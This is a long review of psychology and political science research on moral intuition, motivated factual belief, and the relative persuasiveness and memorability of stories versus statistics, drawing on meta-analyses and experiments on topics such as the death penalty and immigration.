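The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed a more radical explanation, the social intuitionist model, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued that people usually make moral judgments by intuition: an act strikes them as right or wrong without conscious reasoning. They look for reasons afterward, mostly to justify the judgment to other people.

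If Haidt is right, refuting a person's reason for a judgment will rarely change the judgment, because it never depended on that reason. In his model, people can still influence each other. An argument can trigger a new intuition in the listener, and people also absorb their friends' judgments. Haidt accepted that a person can reason their way to a new judgment alone, but thought this was rare.

Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which someone insists an act is wrong but can't give a reason. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed 30 students about several stories, including one about an adult brother and sister who have sex once. The story specifies that they used contraception, kept it secret and came to no harm. Only about a fifth of the students said this was acceptable. The others often mentioned possible harms, such as birth defects.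 When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many students gave up their reasons but kept their judgment.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) disputed this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. Many of their participants didn't believe that the siblings would come to no harm. The original interviewers had discounted this reason because the story ruled it out. Others thought that incest was wrong in itself, which is also a reason, even if they couldn't derive it from a more basic principle. Once the researchers excluded everyone with either reason, hardly anyone was dumbfounded.

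McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that people who agree with a reason a researcher suggests may not have based their judgment on it. They counted a reason only if participants both agreed with it and mentioned it themselves, and in two studies they also checked whether people applied the harm reason consistently to other cases. Few people met the stricter standard, and some dumbfounding reappeared.

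The dispute matters for factual evidence because participants can easily seem to accept more than they do. A death penalty supporter who reads an invented study may agree, for the sake of the experiment, that it found no deterrent effect, while still suspecting that executions save lives. If they then keep their position, they haven't necessarily accepted the fact and ignored it. Royzman and colleagues' findings give researchers a good reason to ask participants both what the study found and what they believe about the real world.

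Reasons can change moral judgments, but in experiments they seldom do. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues asked participants to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the one they had rejected, or for both, and chose again. They changed their minds more often after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but the difference was small. Most kept their first choice regardless of which reasons they read. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side more favorably.

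This fits Haidt's model but doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Researchers describe a dilemma fully at the start, so people may have thought of the main reasons on both sides before choosing. If so, they would learn little from reading those reasons afterward. A new fact about the world could have a larger effect.

### When moral judgment shapes factual belief

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found that moral judgments also influence factual beliefs, whereas the explanations so far assume that people form factual beliefs first and then give them some weight, or none, in their positions. Liu and Ditto argue that people dislike moral conflict, such as believing that an act is wrong but would save lives. They can avoid this conflict by deciding that the act wouldn't save lives.

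The researchers first found this pattern in invented dilemmas like the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to kill one person to save several others. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, they then asked 1,567 visitors to a research website about four real issues, including capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. The link was stronger among people with greater moral conviction and among those who thought they knew more about the subject.

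People who think the death penalty is wrong, for example, "also think it's practically ineffective", Ditto told Murdock, who writes for the University of California's newsroom. But whether the death penalty is wrong and whether it works are logically separate questions.

A correlation like this could also arise if people oppose the death penalty because they think it doesn't work. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment was either moral or immoral in itself. The essays contained no information about its drawbacks or benefits, but they changed what people believed about both. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck also tested the causal link in a national sample of Americans and found that moral values influenced factual beliefs.

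Many people may not think it is a mistake to accept a fact and keep their position. In three studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo (*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*) found that people treat moral considerations as a legitimate reason to believe something the evidence doesn't support, such as a friend's innocence. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (*What is right is right*) propose that people attach moral meaning to an issue and construct factual-sounding justifications for their judgment, which others who share their morals then reinforce.

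This reverse influence helps explain why corrections often don't change positions. If someone believes that executions don't deter murder mainly because they think executions are wrong, changing that belief doesn't take away their reason for opposing executions. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may similarly dislike immigration for other reasons, and then guess a high number of immigrants because it fits how they feel.

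It also makes surveys of knowledge hard to interpret. *Political divide on climate policies is linked to a measurable gap* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Christopher Stockus and Ethan Zell, who tested what people know about climate change. Left-leaning participants generally scored higher than right-leaning ones, and this gap in knowledge was associated with the gap in support for climate policies. According to Marietta College, where Stockus teaches, the pattern appeared in the United States and the United Kingdom.

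The knowledge may have produced the support. But people who already favored climate policies may have been readier to learn facts that supported them, or each side may have picked up its facts and its positions from the same politicians and news sources. Testing people's knowledge once can't separate these possibilities, so researchers need to see what happens when people learn more. Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions*, using a three-hour interactive workshop on climate change in France, and concluded that education can build support for climate policy.

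## Do stories persuade more than statistics?

Neither stories nor statistics are clearly more persuasive on average. Five meta-analyses published since 1997 reached different conclusions, and any average difference they report is small. In many of the underlying experiments, the story and the statistic differed in content as well as form, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

### What the meta-analyses found

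In 1997, Allen and Preiss concluded that statistics persuade slightly more than stories. In an earlier tally of 19 experiments, stories were more persuasive in 13 and statistics in only two, but the tally didn't measure the size of each difference. Accounts of Allen and Preiss's result differ. One gives a correlation of 0.101 between type of evidence and persuasion across 15 investigations, while *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (Allen, Bruflat and colleagues, 2000) gives 0.074 across 16 comparisons with 1,836 participants.

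Later researchers asked when each form does better. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages by Zebregs and colleagues, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (2020), which covered 61 papers, by Freling and colleagues, found that stories did better when emotional stakes were high because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the reader was personally affected, and that statistics did better otherwise.

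Xu (2023) combined 65 comparisons from 50 studies, with 13,113 participants, and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between stories and statistics (r = 0.016, 95% CI −0.014 to 0.045). Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories about environmental problems increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions.

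The table converts three of these correlations into more familiar units. The third column uses a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. The last column shows how many people would favor a policy after reading each form if readers as a whole were evenly split.

| Correlation | Difference in SD | Difference on a 100-point scale | In favor after the better and the worse form |
|---|---|---|---|
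| 0.101 (Allen and Preiss, higher figure) | 0.20 | 6 points | 54% and 46% |
| 0.074 (Allen and Preiss, lower figure) | 0.15 | 4 points | 53% and 47% |
| 0.016 (Xu) | 0.03 | 1 point | 50.6% and 49.4% |

A gap of 0.20 SD would matter because it is about as large as the average effect of new information in Coppock's 20 experiments. Xu's estimate comes from about seven times as many people and is much smaller, with a confidence interval whose upper end is 0.09 SD.

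### Small samples and missing studies

Most of these experiments were too small to detect differences of this size. Xu's comparisons averaged about 200 participants, and the smallest had 20. If reliably detecting a difference of 0.20 SD takes about 1,000 people, 200 are enough only for differences of about 0.45 SD or more. A small experiment can easily favor stories or statistics by chance.

Experiments are hard to interpret when the more persuasive form of evidence changes with the topic. In *Persuasive effects of story and statistical evidence*, Baesler (1997) gave 100 students messages on three topics and found that whether stories or statistics persuaded more depended on the topic. Students rated the statistics as more scientific and the stories as more personal, but neither quality was related to how persuasive the messages were. The topic may have made a real difference, but 100 students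 are too few to be confident that it did.

Publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, could also distort the evidence. A large advantage for either stories or statistics makes an interesting article, so published results could be exaggerated in both directions. The average difference would then stay near zero, but the choice between stories and statistics would seem to matter more in particular situations than it does.

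Political advertising offers a rare set of experiments without this problem. Hewitt et al. (2024) analyzed a complete archive of 617 ads that 51 American campaigns had tested on one platform, with more than 500,000 respondents. Some ads persuaded more than others, but common theories about what makes an ad persuasive were of limited help in predicting which ones, and how much they helped depended on the context.

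### Can a story and a statistic have the same content?

It is hard to match a story and a statistic for content. Allen and colleagues illustrate the two forms with messages about drugs in high schools. In the story, Joan earned straight A's until she started using crack cocaine, and within a year she was in jail for theft and prostitution. In the statistical message, a study of 2,000 California students found that grades fell by a point for 90% of drug users, and that half of those who used crack left school early.

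If readers found Joan's story more persuasive, the reason might just be that jail is worse than bad grades. An experimenter could fix this by having Joan drop out of school instead. But readers still wouldn't learn from the story how common her experience was, while they would also learn from the statistic that half of crack users stayed in school. The experimenter could add that half of crack users end up like Joan, but the message would then contain a statistic.

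A statistic and a story can never have exactly the same content, because a statistic measures how often something happens and a story describes how one event led to another. Researchers can still keep the subject and the outcome the same. On the death penalty, for example, they can test whether the number of people exonerated persuades more than the story of one exonerated prisoner.

Even when a story and a statistic address the same subject and outcome, Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect them to be equally persuasive. A well-run study of 2,000 students is much better evidence of what drugs usually do than the story of one student whom a speaker chose to make a point. If the two persuade equally, people are probably giving single cases too much weight or large studies too little, unless the story contains useful information that the study lacks.

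In a 2025 article, political scientists Peter Dinesen, Clara Vandeweerdt and Kim Sønderskov compared different kinds of evidence of discrimination against ethnic minorities. One was an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matching job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity. Another was an account of a Lebanese teenager who was turned down for a job. According to Aarhus University, the single account could be as persuasive as the audit study about how widespread discrimination is. One rejection is very weak evidence of how common discrimination is, so readers apparently took the teenager's experience as typical.

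An advocate may sometimes do better with an anecdote than with a statistic, even if the audience is perfectly rational. Bardhi and Bobkova show this in a mathematical model of an advocate trying to win over skeptical citizens whose circumstances differ. In the model, everyone responds more strongly to a statistic because it covers more people. But a single case can be far better or worse than the average, so an anecdote is more likely to be very favorable. That risk can be worth taking when the advocate needs to convince only a narrow group.

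### Immigration facts and a hardworking immigrant

The largest political comparison of stories and statistics has the same problem as Joan's story. For *Immigration and Redistribution*, Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023) surveyed about 22,500 people in six countries in 2018. Some watched one of three short videos, chosen at random, and the rest watched none. One video gave the true share of immigrants in the viewer's country, and another showed which regions immigrants came from. The third showed a day in the life of an immigrant who worked long hours, studied at night and hoped to start a small business.

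| Measure (average without a video) | Share video | Origins video | Story video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of the immigrant share (17.0 points) | −4.9 points | +2.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Say immigrants are poor through lack of effort (36%) | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | −5.4 points |
| Say immigration is not a problem (25%) | +2.4 points | +0.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Overall support for immigration | +0.04 SD | +0.01 SD | +0.07 SD |

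The story raised overall support the most, but only by about 0.03 SD more than the share video. Each estimate in the last row has a standard error of about 0.02 SD, so this difference could be due to chance. The two videos were equally effective at changing views on whether immigration is a problem.

The videos also addressed different beliefs. In the same survey, people who thought that immigrants take advantage of the welfare system were much less supportive of immigration, while people's guesses about the number of immigrants, which the share video corrected, were unrelated to their support. The story challenged the first belief, which seemed to affect support. A video with statistics on how many hours immigrants work might have done as well, so the experiment is better evidence for choosing a relevant subject than for choosing a story.

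None of the videos clearly increased support for higher taxes on the rich or more social spending, although people who saw the story wanted slightly more of the budget to go to education. Alesina and colleagues suggest that any message about immigration also reduces support for redistribution by bringing the topic to mind. When they asked people about immigration first, without giving them any information, people wanted a tax rate for the richest 1% that was about 2 percentage points lower. The story offset this slightly more than the facts did.

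### Other political comparisons

In smaller experiments on immigration, neither stories nor statistics are consistently more persuasive. Yousefi, Echterbeck and colleagues summarize two of these experiments in *Reducing Negative Attitudes Towards Immigrants*. In *How to improve attitudes toward disliked groups* (2016), which had 601 American participants, statistical messages changed attitudes more than stories did, though the effects were small. Facchini and colleagues found that stories and statistics both made people in Japan more willing to accept immigrants, with no systematic difference between the two.

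In a 2025 experiment by Yousefi and colleagues, 349 British participants each read one story and one statistical argument, either both favorable to immigrants or both unfavorable. Participants' attitudes moved slightly in the direction of what they read. But the stories were about culture and assimilation while the statistics were about crime, so the experiment can't separate the effect of form from the effect of content.

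In a Japanese survey, people who read about the plight of a single mother were more likely to support higher spending on poverty relief than people who read what share of single parents live in poverty. Both messages were about the same problem, but the story may have told readers more about what poverty is like.

British researchers found that an anecdote clearly affected people's views of a policy only when it was negative. BR-UK's *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support* describes an experiment with just over 300 people and six unpopular policies, including a tax on meat and limits on household energy use. Participants gave their views before and after reading a statistic, an anecdote, both or only a short explanation of the policy. Neither favorable statistics nor favorable anecdotes had a noticeable effect. An anecdote against a policy lowered both support for it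 and belief that it would work, but less so when paired with a favorable statistic.

BR-UK's account doesn't mention a version with unfavorable statistics, so the anecdotes may have worked because they were negative. They may also have contained new arguments. One suggested that rich people would pay their way out of energy limits, an objection about fairness that someone could make just as well without a story.

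### The particular argument matters more than its type

An experiment that compares one story with one statistic may not show which form persuades more, because a different story or statistic might give a different result. To address this problem, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022) tested 336 arguments in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*. For each of 14 types of political argument, such as appeals to expertise, moral claims and metaphors, they wrote one argument for and one against each of 12 British policies. They considered including personal stories but found them too difficult to write for every issue, so the experiment doesn't directly compare stories with statistics.

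In June 2019, 3,317 people read pairs of arguments on four issues and picked the more persuasive one in each pair. Appeals to expertise did best on average, and arguments about costs and benefits also did well. Metaphors and personal attacks did worst. But the differences between types of argument were modest, and much smaller than the differences among arguments of the same type. Comparisons with other countries, for instance, were among the best arguments for nationalizing the railways and among the worst for closing large stores on the day after Christmas.

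Blumenau and Lauderdale also checked whether measurable features of the wording explained why some arguments were more persuasive. The proportion of words about numbers and quantities had no clear effect. Longer arguments did somewhat better, and there was weak evidence that emotional language helped.

People are poor judges of what persuades them, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,600 new participants in February 2020. Some read the strongest arguments for a policy and the weakest against it, and others read the reverse. Support for a sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group (95% confidence interval 13 to 24 points). On five other issues, the estimated difference was more than 10 points.

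By comparison, the average difference Xu found between stories and statistics amounts to about one percentage point on an evenly divided issue. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Blumenau and Lauderdale deliberately used their best and worst arguments. But a campaigner probably has more to gain by testing several messages than by deciding in advance to use stories or statistics.

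### Messages that combine both forms

A campaigner can also use a story and a statistic together. Allen and colleagues tested this with 1,270 students and 15 messages on subjects such as the validity of a college entrance exam and women's use of cosmetics. Each message came in four versions of about the same length, so the combined version didn't have the advantage of being longer. Students answered five questions about how much they agreed with the message's conclusion.

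| Evidence in the message | Average agreement | Difference from no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.22 | |
| Story only | 17.32 | 0.02 SD |
| Statistics only | 17.58 | 0.07 SD |
| Both | 17.91 | 0.13 SD |

Allen and colleagues had predicted this order, and a statistical test supported the overall upward trend. They concluded that statistics beat stories and that a combination beats either one alone. The evidence for these individual comparisons is weaker than that conclusion suggests. If the four groups were of equal size, each difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.08 SD. Statistics beat stories by only 0.05 SD, and the combined message beat statistics alone by about 0.06 SD, so either difference could easily be due to chance.

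It is still reasonable to combine stories and statistics, because nothing suggests that doing so causes harm, and each may make up for the other's weaknesses. In the British experiment, a statistic softened the effect of a negative anecdote. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019) found in five experiments that people who used stories seemed warmer, while those who used statistics seemed more competent. Allen and colleagues found no difference in how credible the writer seemed, but their measure mixed knowledge with sincerity and trustworthiness, so opposite effects could have canceled out.

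### When each form has the edge

Statistics are probably slightly better for changing what people think, and stories for changing what they intend to do. Zebregs and colleagues say this is because statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, while stories and intentions involve more feeling. Choi and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Environmental stories increased intentions, but they also made environmental risks seem greater, and a judgment of risk is at least partly a belief. Intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, since people don't always do what they say they will.

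Stories also seem to persuade more than statistics when a subject is frightening or personal. The pattern Freling and colleagues found supports this, as does Xu's finding that stories worked better in health messages that encouraged prevention. Zebregs and colleagues, however, found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes about health, perhaps because the meta-analyses included different mixtures of outcomes. Topics were also not randomly assigned to the experiments, so stories may do better on severe threats only because researchers who study those threats write more gripping stories.

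Freling and colleagues' pattern doesn't clearly predict whether stories or statistics would persuade more on capital punishment. Execution is an extremely severe threat, which should favor stories. But capital punishment isn't a health issue, and most people expect execution to happen only to others, both of which should favor statistics.

The way a statistic or story is presented also affects its influence. Adam Levine and Yanna Krupnikov compared kinds of evidence about the cost of American health care. Percentages and stories both encouraged political action more than raw numbers did, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Finds People Are More Politically Engaged by Anecdotes, Percent-Based Evidence* (2019). In Choi and colleagues' meta-analysis, statistics affected attitudes more when they concerned the reader's local area, and stories increased the sense of risk more when they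 were on video.

Stories may have a further advantage outside experiments, where people choose what to read. *The Personal is Political* (2025) took people's preferences into account and found that personal accounts of abortion reached a broader audience and were more persuasive than other appeals. Most experimenters can't detect an advantage in reach because they assign people a message.

Stories can also mislead people for longer. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) compared how false stories and false numbers affected online participants who were paid for accurate answers. The false stories still had a substantial effect on what participants believed, while the false numbers had little or none. This could make an invented anecdote harder to correct than an invented statistic, even if the two were equally persuasive at first.

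## How do stories persuade, and how long does the effect last?

People who become absorbed in a story tend to agree with the beliefs it implies, and they remember stories better than statistics. Psychologists have suggested that stories persuade by absorbing people, discouraging objections, making people identify with a character, or arousing emotion toward one victim. Some of these explanations have better support than others. The evidence that people remember stories better is stronger, although it comes mostly from experiments on product reviews. Over one day, the effect of statistics on people's beliefs fell by 73%, while the effect of stories fell by 32%.

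### Getting absorbed in a story

Researchers call absorption in a story "transportation". In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) describe it as a blend of attention, mental imagery and feeling. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may lose sight of facts that contradict the story. Green and Brock measured transportation by asking readers to rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it".

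In three of their four experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. The story contains no explicit argument, but a reader could conclude from it that malls are dangerous or that psychiatric patients need more supervision. The more absorbed half of the students gave answers closer to these conclusions. In the largest of the three experiments, with 274 students, they rated violence about 0.3 SD more likely than the other half did. They also favored restricting psychiatric patients by about 0.16 SD more. That difference could have been chance in that experiment alone, but it was clearer when the three experiments were combined.

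Green and Brock checked whether students who already feared violence found the story more absorbing. They asked 50 students for their beliefs several weeks before the reading, and those beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock tried to reduce absorption by telling some readers to look for words and sentences too hard for a fourth-grader. These readers were less absorbed in a story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice, and their beliefs about loyalty and friendship were less in line with it. This is the best evidence that absorption itself persuades, although people looking for hard words may also have taken in less of the story.

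But absorption in a story, or transportation, seems to explain little of the advantage stories have over other messages. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-story message, such as a list of reasons. Stories were 0.14 SD more persuasive right after people read or watched them. Absorption accounted for only about 0.01 SD of this, though few of the experiments had measured it.

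*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes research in which people who were more absorbed in a story also thought more about themselves and the real world. Memories that fit a story can strengthen its message, while memories that contradict it may lead a person to read critically and stop being absorbed. Someone whose brother was murdered might therefore resist even a well-told, sympathetic story about a man on death row.

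### Raising fewer objections

Stories may also persuade by reducing counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message while taking it in. Edwards and Smith found that people search for objections to arguments they disagree with. A reader absorbed in a story may not want to interrupt it to do this, or may not realize that the story could change their views.

Green and Brock asked 69 students to circle anything in the story "Murder at the Mall" that seemed false to them. Students who were more absorbed circled less. Absorption may have kept them from noticing flaws, or noticing flaws may have kept the other students from becoming absorbed. The experiment was too small to show whether finding fewer flaws led to any change in beliefs.

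Objections to a story are also harder to count than objections to an argument. Students in another of the experiments listed their thoughts and wrote comments such as "Horrifying", which neither supported nor opposed a claim about malls or psychiatric patients. A reader may raise few objections to a story simply because it doesn't state a claim to object to.

Even telling readers that a story was made up had little effect. Green and Brock presented the murder story to some students as a newspaper report and to others as fiction. In one experiment, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. The label didn't change how absorbed the students were, and it had almost no effect on their beliefs. Many students later misremembered the label, but the results were similar among those who remembered it correctly. A dream about a stabbing is hardly evidence of how often stabbings happen, so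 these readers apparently weren't judging the story as evidence.

### Identifying with a character

Identification means temporarily taking on a character's perspective and goals. It often accompanies transportation, but a reader can be absorbed in a story without taking on any one character's perspective. Green and Appel cite several studies in which identification helped explain why people's attitudes changed.

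Researchers can test whether a story's perspective affects readers' attitudes by telling the same events from different points of view. De Graaf and colleagues did this in 2012 and found that readers' attitudes leaned toward those of the character whose perspective they had read. A similar experiment on capital punishment could describe one murder and trial through the eyes of either the victim's sister or the condemned man's mother. If the two versions contained the same facts but led readers to different positions, the facts couldn't explain the difference.

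Liking a character seems to matter less than identifying with one. In Green and Brock's largest experiment with the murder story, absorbed readers thought more highly of Katie and her older sibling. But this higher opinion helped explain only one of the four beliefs the researchers measured, whether crime pays.

### Feeling for one victim

A single victim may arouse more emotion than many victims, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported the best-known evidence for it in *Sympathy and Callousness*. They paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter asking them to donate to Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing hunger, and others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans.

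In one experiment by Small and colleagues, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the statistics. When the letter included both, they gave $1.43. Small and colleagues argued that statistics make people think more analytically, which weakens their sympathy. If so, adding a statistic to a story could make the story less persuasive.

In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) tried to replicate two of these experiments with about 1,000 online participants. They found no sign that people were more generous to an identified victim. Their estimate was close to zero and precise enough to rule out an effect of the original size. They also reanalyzed an earlier meta-analysis and found signs of publication bias.

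Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, so the effect might still appear when people donate real money. For now, the effect is a weak basis for expecting one victim's story to change political positions. Donating to a hungry child is also easier than changing a view about punishment, because donors don't have to admit they were wrong.

### What people remember the next day

A story can have a lasting effect on beliefs only if people remember something of it. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) compared how quickly stories and statistics lose their influence in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*. The details below come from their 2022 working paper.

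Participants considered three imaginary products, such as a restaurant, a bicycle and a video game, and guessed how likely a randomly chosen review of each was to be positive. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the best first guess was 50%. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $30.

For one product, participants then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a story, which was one randomly selected review with a description of the reviewer's experience. In one story, a rude waiter serves a man named Justin stale fish, and Justin decides never to return. Participants learned nothing more about the third product. They guessed immediately, and once more a day later, without seeing the information again. The analysis included 985 people.

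| Average result | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief immediately, in percentage points | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Shift remaining a day later | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Remembered what kind of information it was and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

Statistics had slightly more effect at first, but a day later stories had more than twice the effect of statistics. Graeber and colleagues attribute the later change to memory, because any difference in how convincing the two forms were should already have shown in the first guess.

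One review moved people almost as much as a statistic, which is similar to what Bayes' rule recommends. For someone who knows nothing about a restaurant, a single randomly chosen bad review should lower the estimated share of good reviews from 50% to about a third, and so should 4 good reviews out of 13. This applies less to politics, where people usually know more to begin with and advocates don't choose their stories at random.

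The experiment also shows why it matters when researchers ask their questions. Suppose a statistic moves a belief by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 15. These starting shifts are invented, but if they fade at the published rates, the next day's effects are:

- statistic: 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 points
- story: 15 × 0.68 = 10.2 points

A researcher who measured beliefs only on the first day would conclude that the statistic was more persuasive. The statistic would have needed to move the belief by about 38 points at first to match the story's effect a day later.

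### Why statistics are easier to forget

Most of the fading came from people who forgot the information altogether. For both stories and statistics, people who remembered what kind of information they had seen and whether it was positive changed their guesses very little overnight, while the guesses of those who didn't remember went back to nearly 50%. Only 7% of people could recall the exact statistic, while 45% mentioned details from the story without being asked.

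Graeber and colleagues explain this with a model in which a cue, such as the question about the restaurant, brings similar memories to mind. The right memory has to compete with others that also resemble the cue, which psychologists call interference. In the simplest version of the model:

chance of recalling the right memory = 1 ÷ (1 + total similarity of the competing memories)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the 1 inside the brackets stands for the right memory, which matches the cue perfectly. Suppose two other memories compete with it. Statistics tend to resemble one another, so each competitor might have a similarity of 0.8. The chance of recalling the right statistic is then 1 ÷ 2.6, or 38%. A story about stale sushi is more distinctive, so each competitor might have a similarity of 0.3, and the chance rises to 1 ÷ 1.6, or 63%. These similarities are invented to illustrate how a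 distinctive memory is easier to recall.

If the model is right, stories should lose most of their advantage when no other memories compete with the one people need to recall. Graeber and colleagues tested this by telling people about one, three or six products. With one product, the effect of statistics lasted about as well as the effect of stories. The gap widened with more products, mainly because people forgot more of the statistics.

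Stories should also be easier to forget when they resemble each other. In another experiment, all participants read the same favorable story about a bar, along with unfavorable stories about a café and a restaurant. When the three stories were about different things, the bar story moved beliefs by 18.7 points at first and 4.4 points a day later, a loss of about three-quarters. When all three described the building's interior, almost none of the effect remained. The rate at which stories fade is therefore not fixed at 32%. A person who has read many similar accounts of exonerated prisoners may remember few of them individually.

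Adding detail can help people remember a statistic, even if they make the detail up. The researchers asked some participants who had seen a statistic, or a bare review with no description, to imagine what a typical review might say. Imagining a review gave them no new information and hardly changed their immediate guesses. But a day later, 43% of them remembered the information correctly, compared with 33% of those who hadn't imagined a review. The information also still shifted their beliefs by 7.3 points, compared with 5.4 points for the others.

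These experiments didn't test contested political issues. Participants had no stake in whether an imaginary restaurant was good, and no earlier opinion of it to defend. When they forgot the evidence, their guesses returned to 50%. A person who forgets evidence about the death penalty would probably return to whatever they believed before, and could look as if they had rejected the evidence from the start. Political messages are also often repeated, which could slow the forgetting.

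### Do stories keep their advantage for longer?

Oschatz and Marker looked at much longer delays of one to 180 days, averaging about two months. All 14 of their experiments measured the effects of a single message immediately and later. The table shows how much more persuasive stories were than other messages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Immediately (SD) | Later (SD) |
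|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behavior | Not measured | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |

Stories kept a small advantage for attitudes and intentions. For beliefs, Oschatz and Marker found no detectable difference at either time. Graeber and colleagues' results suggest that stories' advantage for beliefs should grow over time. Oschatz and Marker's estimates rise from 0.02 to 0.11 SD, but they are too imprecise to show whether the advantage grew.

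The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Oschatz and Marker compared stories with all kinds of other messages, many of which probably contained reasons and explanations that are easier to remember than a bare number. Their results also show only the difference in effect between stories and other messages, so if both effects faded, the advantage of stories could stay the same even though people had forgotten most of what they read.

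Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists, but they also found that it shrank by 0.002 SD per day. They describe this decline as close to zero. Over 60 days, however, it adds up to 0.12 SD, almost as large as the whole advantage, which makes their conclusion less certain. The experiments with longer delays may also have differed in other ways, and 14 experiments are too few to separate these differences from the effect of time.

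All but two of the experiments were about health, so they provide little evidence about politics. The later advantage was larger in laboratories (0.36 SD) than in everyday settings (0.11 SD), perhaps because people in a laboratory have little to do except pay attention to the story. However, only four experiments took place in laboratories.

### When a vivid story misleads

A story can keep influencing people after they learn it is irrelevant. Musolff and colleagues asked 1,500 people to guess what share of analysts had rated an imaginary company positively. The best first guess was again 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's verdict that the company was good or bad, alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism. They knew there was an even chance the verdict was about a different company.

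When participants learned that the analyst's verdict was about a different company, they should have returned to 50%. Those who had seen only the verdict ended an average of 1.3 points away, in the direction of the verdict. Those who had also read or watched the analyst's explanation remained 4.2 points away. The effect is small, but the explanations were generic and participants had no reason to care about the companies.

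In another version, the researchers warned participants beforehand that the information was irrelevant, but the explanation still moved their guesses by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the verdict alone. When the researchers made the explanations more neutral, the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance, so the praise and criticism probably mattered more than the amount of detail.

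Musolff and colleagues think that a glowing description makes people imagine a successful company, which raises their estimate before they consciously weigh the evidence. When they learn that the description is irrelevant, they discard the evidence but keep the higher starting point. Some know this is happening but still can't fully correct for it. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them. People were also more confident in their guesses after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict, though their guesses were less accurate.

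Irrelevant details can also make people discard good evidence. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (*Fooling Yourself*, 2026) asked 379 participants at the University of Siena to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. In each of ten rounds, the clue had a 45% chance of naming the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of naming the innocent one, and a 25% chance of naming neither. Participants knew these probabilities and were paid for accuracy.

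A clue that names a suspect is 1.5 times as likely to appear if that suspect is guilty as if the other is. Someone who starts at 50% and sees three more clues naming one suspect than the other should be about 77% sure that the first is guilty. A clue that names neither suspect should not change this estimate. But after such a clue, many participants went back to exactly 50%, as if they had learned nothing from the earlier clues.

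| How participants received the uninformative signal | Average change in belief, in percentage points | Participants who typically returned to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A clue in the story that named neither suspect | 14.2 | 37% |
| A white ball, in a version with colored balls drawn from urns | 10.3 | 22% |
| A message in the story saying there was no new information | 5.1 | 9% |

Participants who went back to 50% after a useless clue seem to have set aside what they had learned, rather than just reporting that the clue was uninformative. When the next useful clue arrived, they generally updated from 50% and not from their earlier belief.

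The irrelevant clues caused the problem more than the story itself did, because people rarely returned to 50% when the same story included a plain message that there was no news. A writer could therefore keep the story and cut the irrelevant details. But those details may make the story easier to remember, as the imagined reviews did for statistics, so a communicator may have to choose between a message that people remember and one that helps them judge the evidence correctly.

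## Do personal stories help across moral disagreements?

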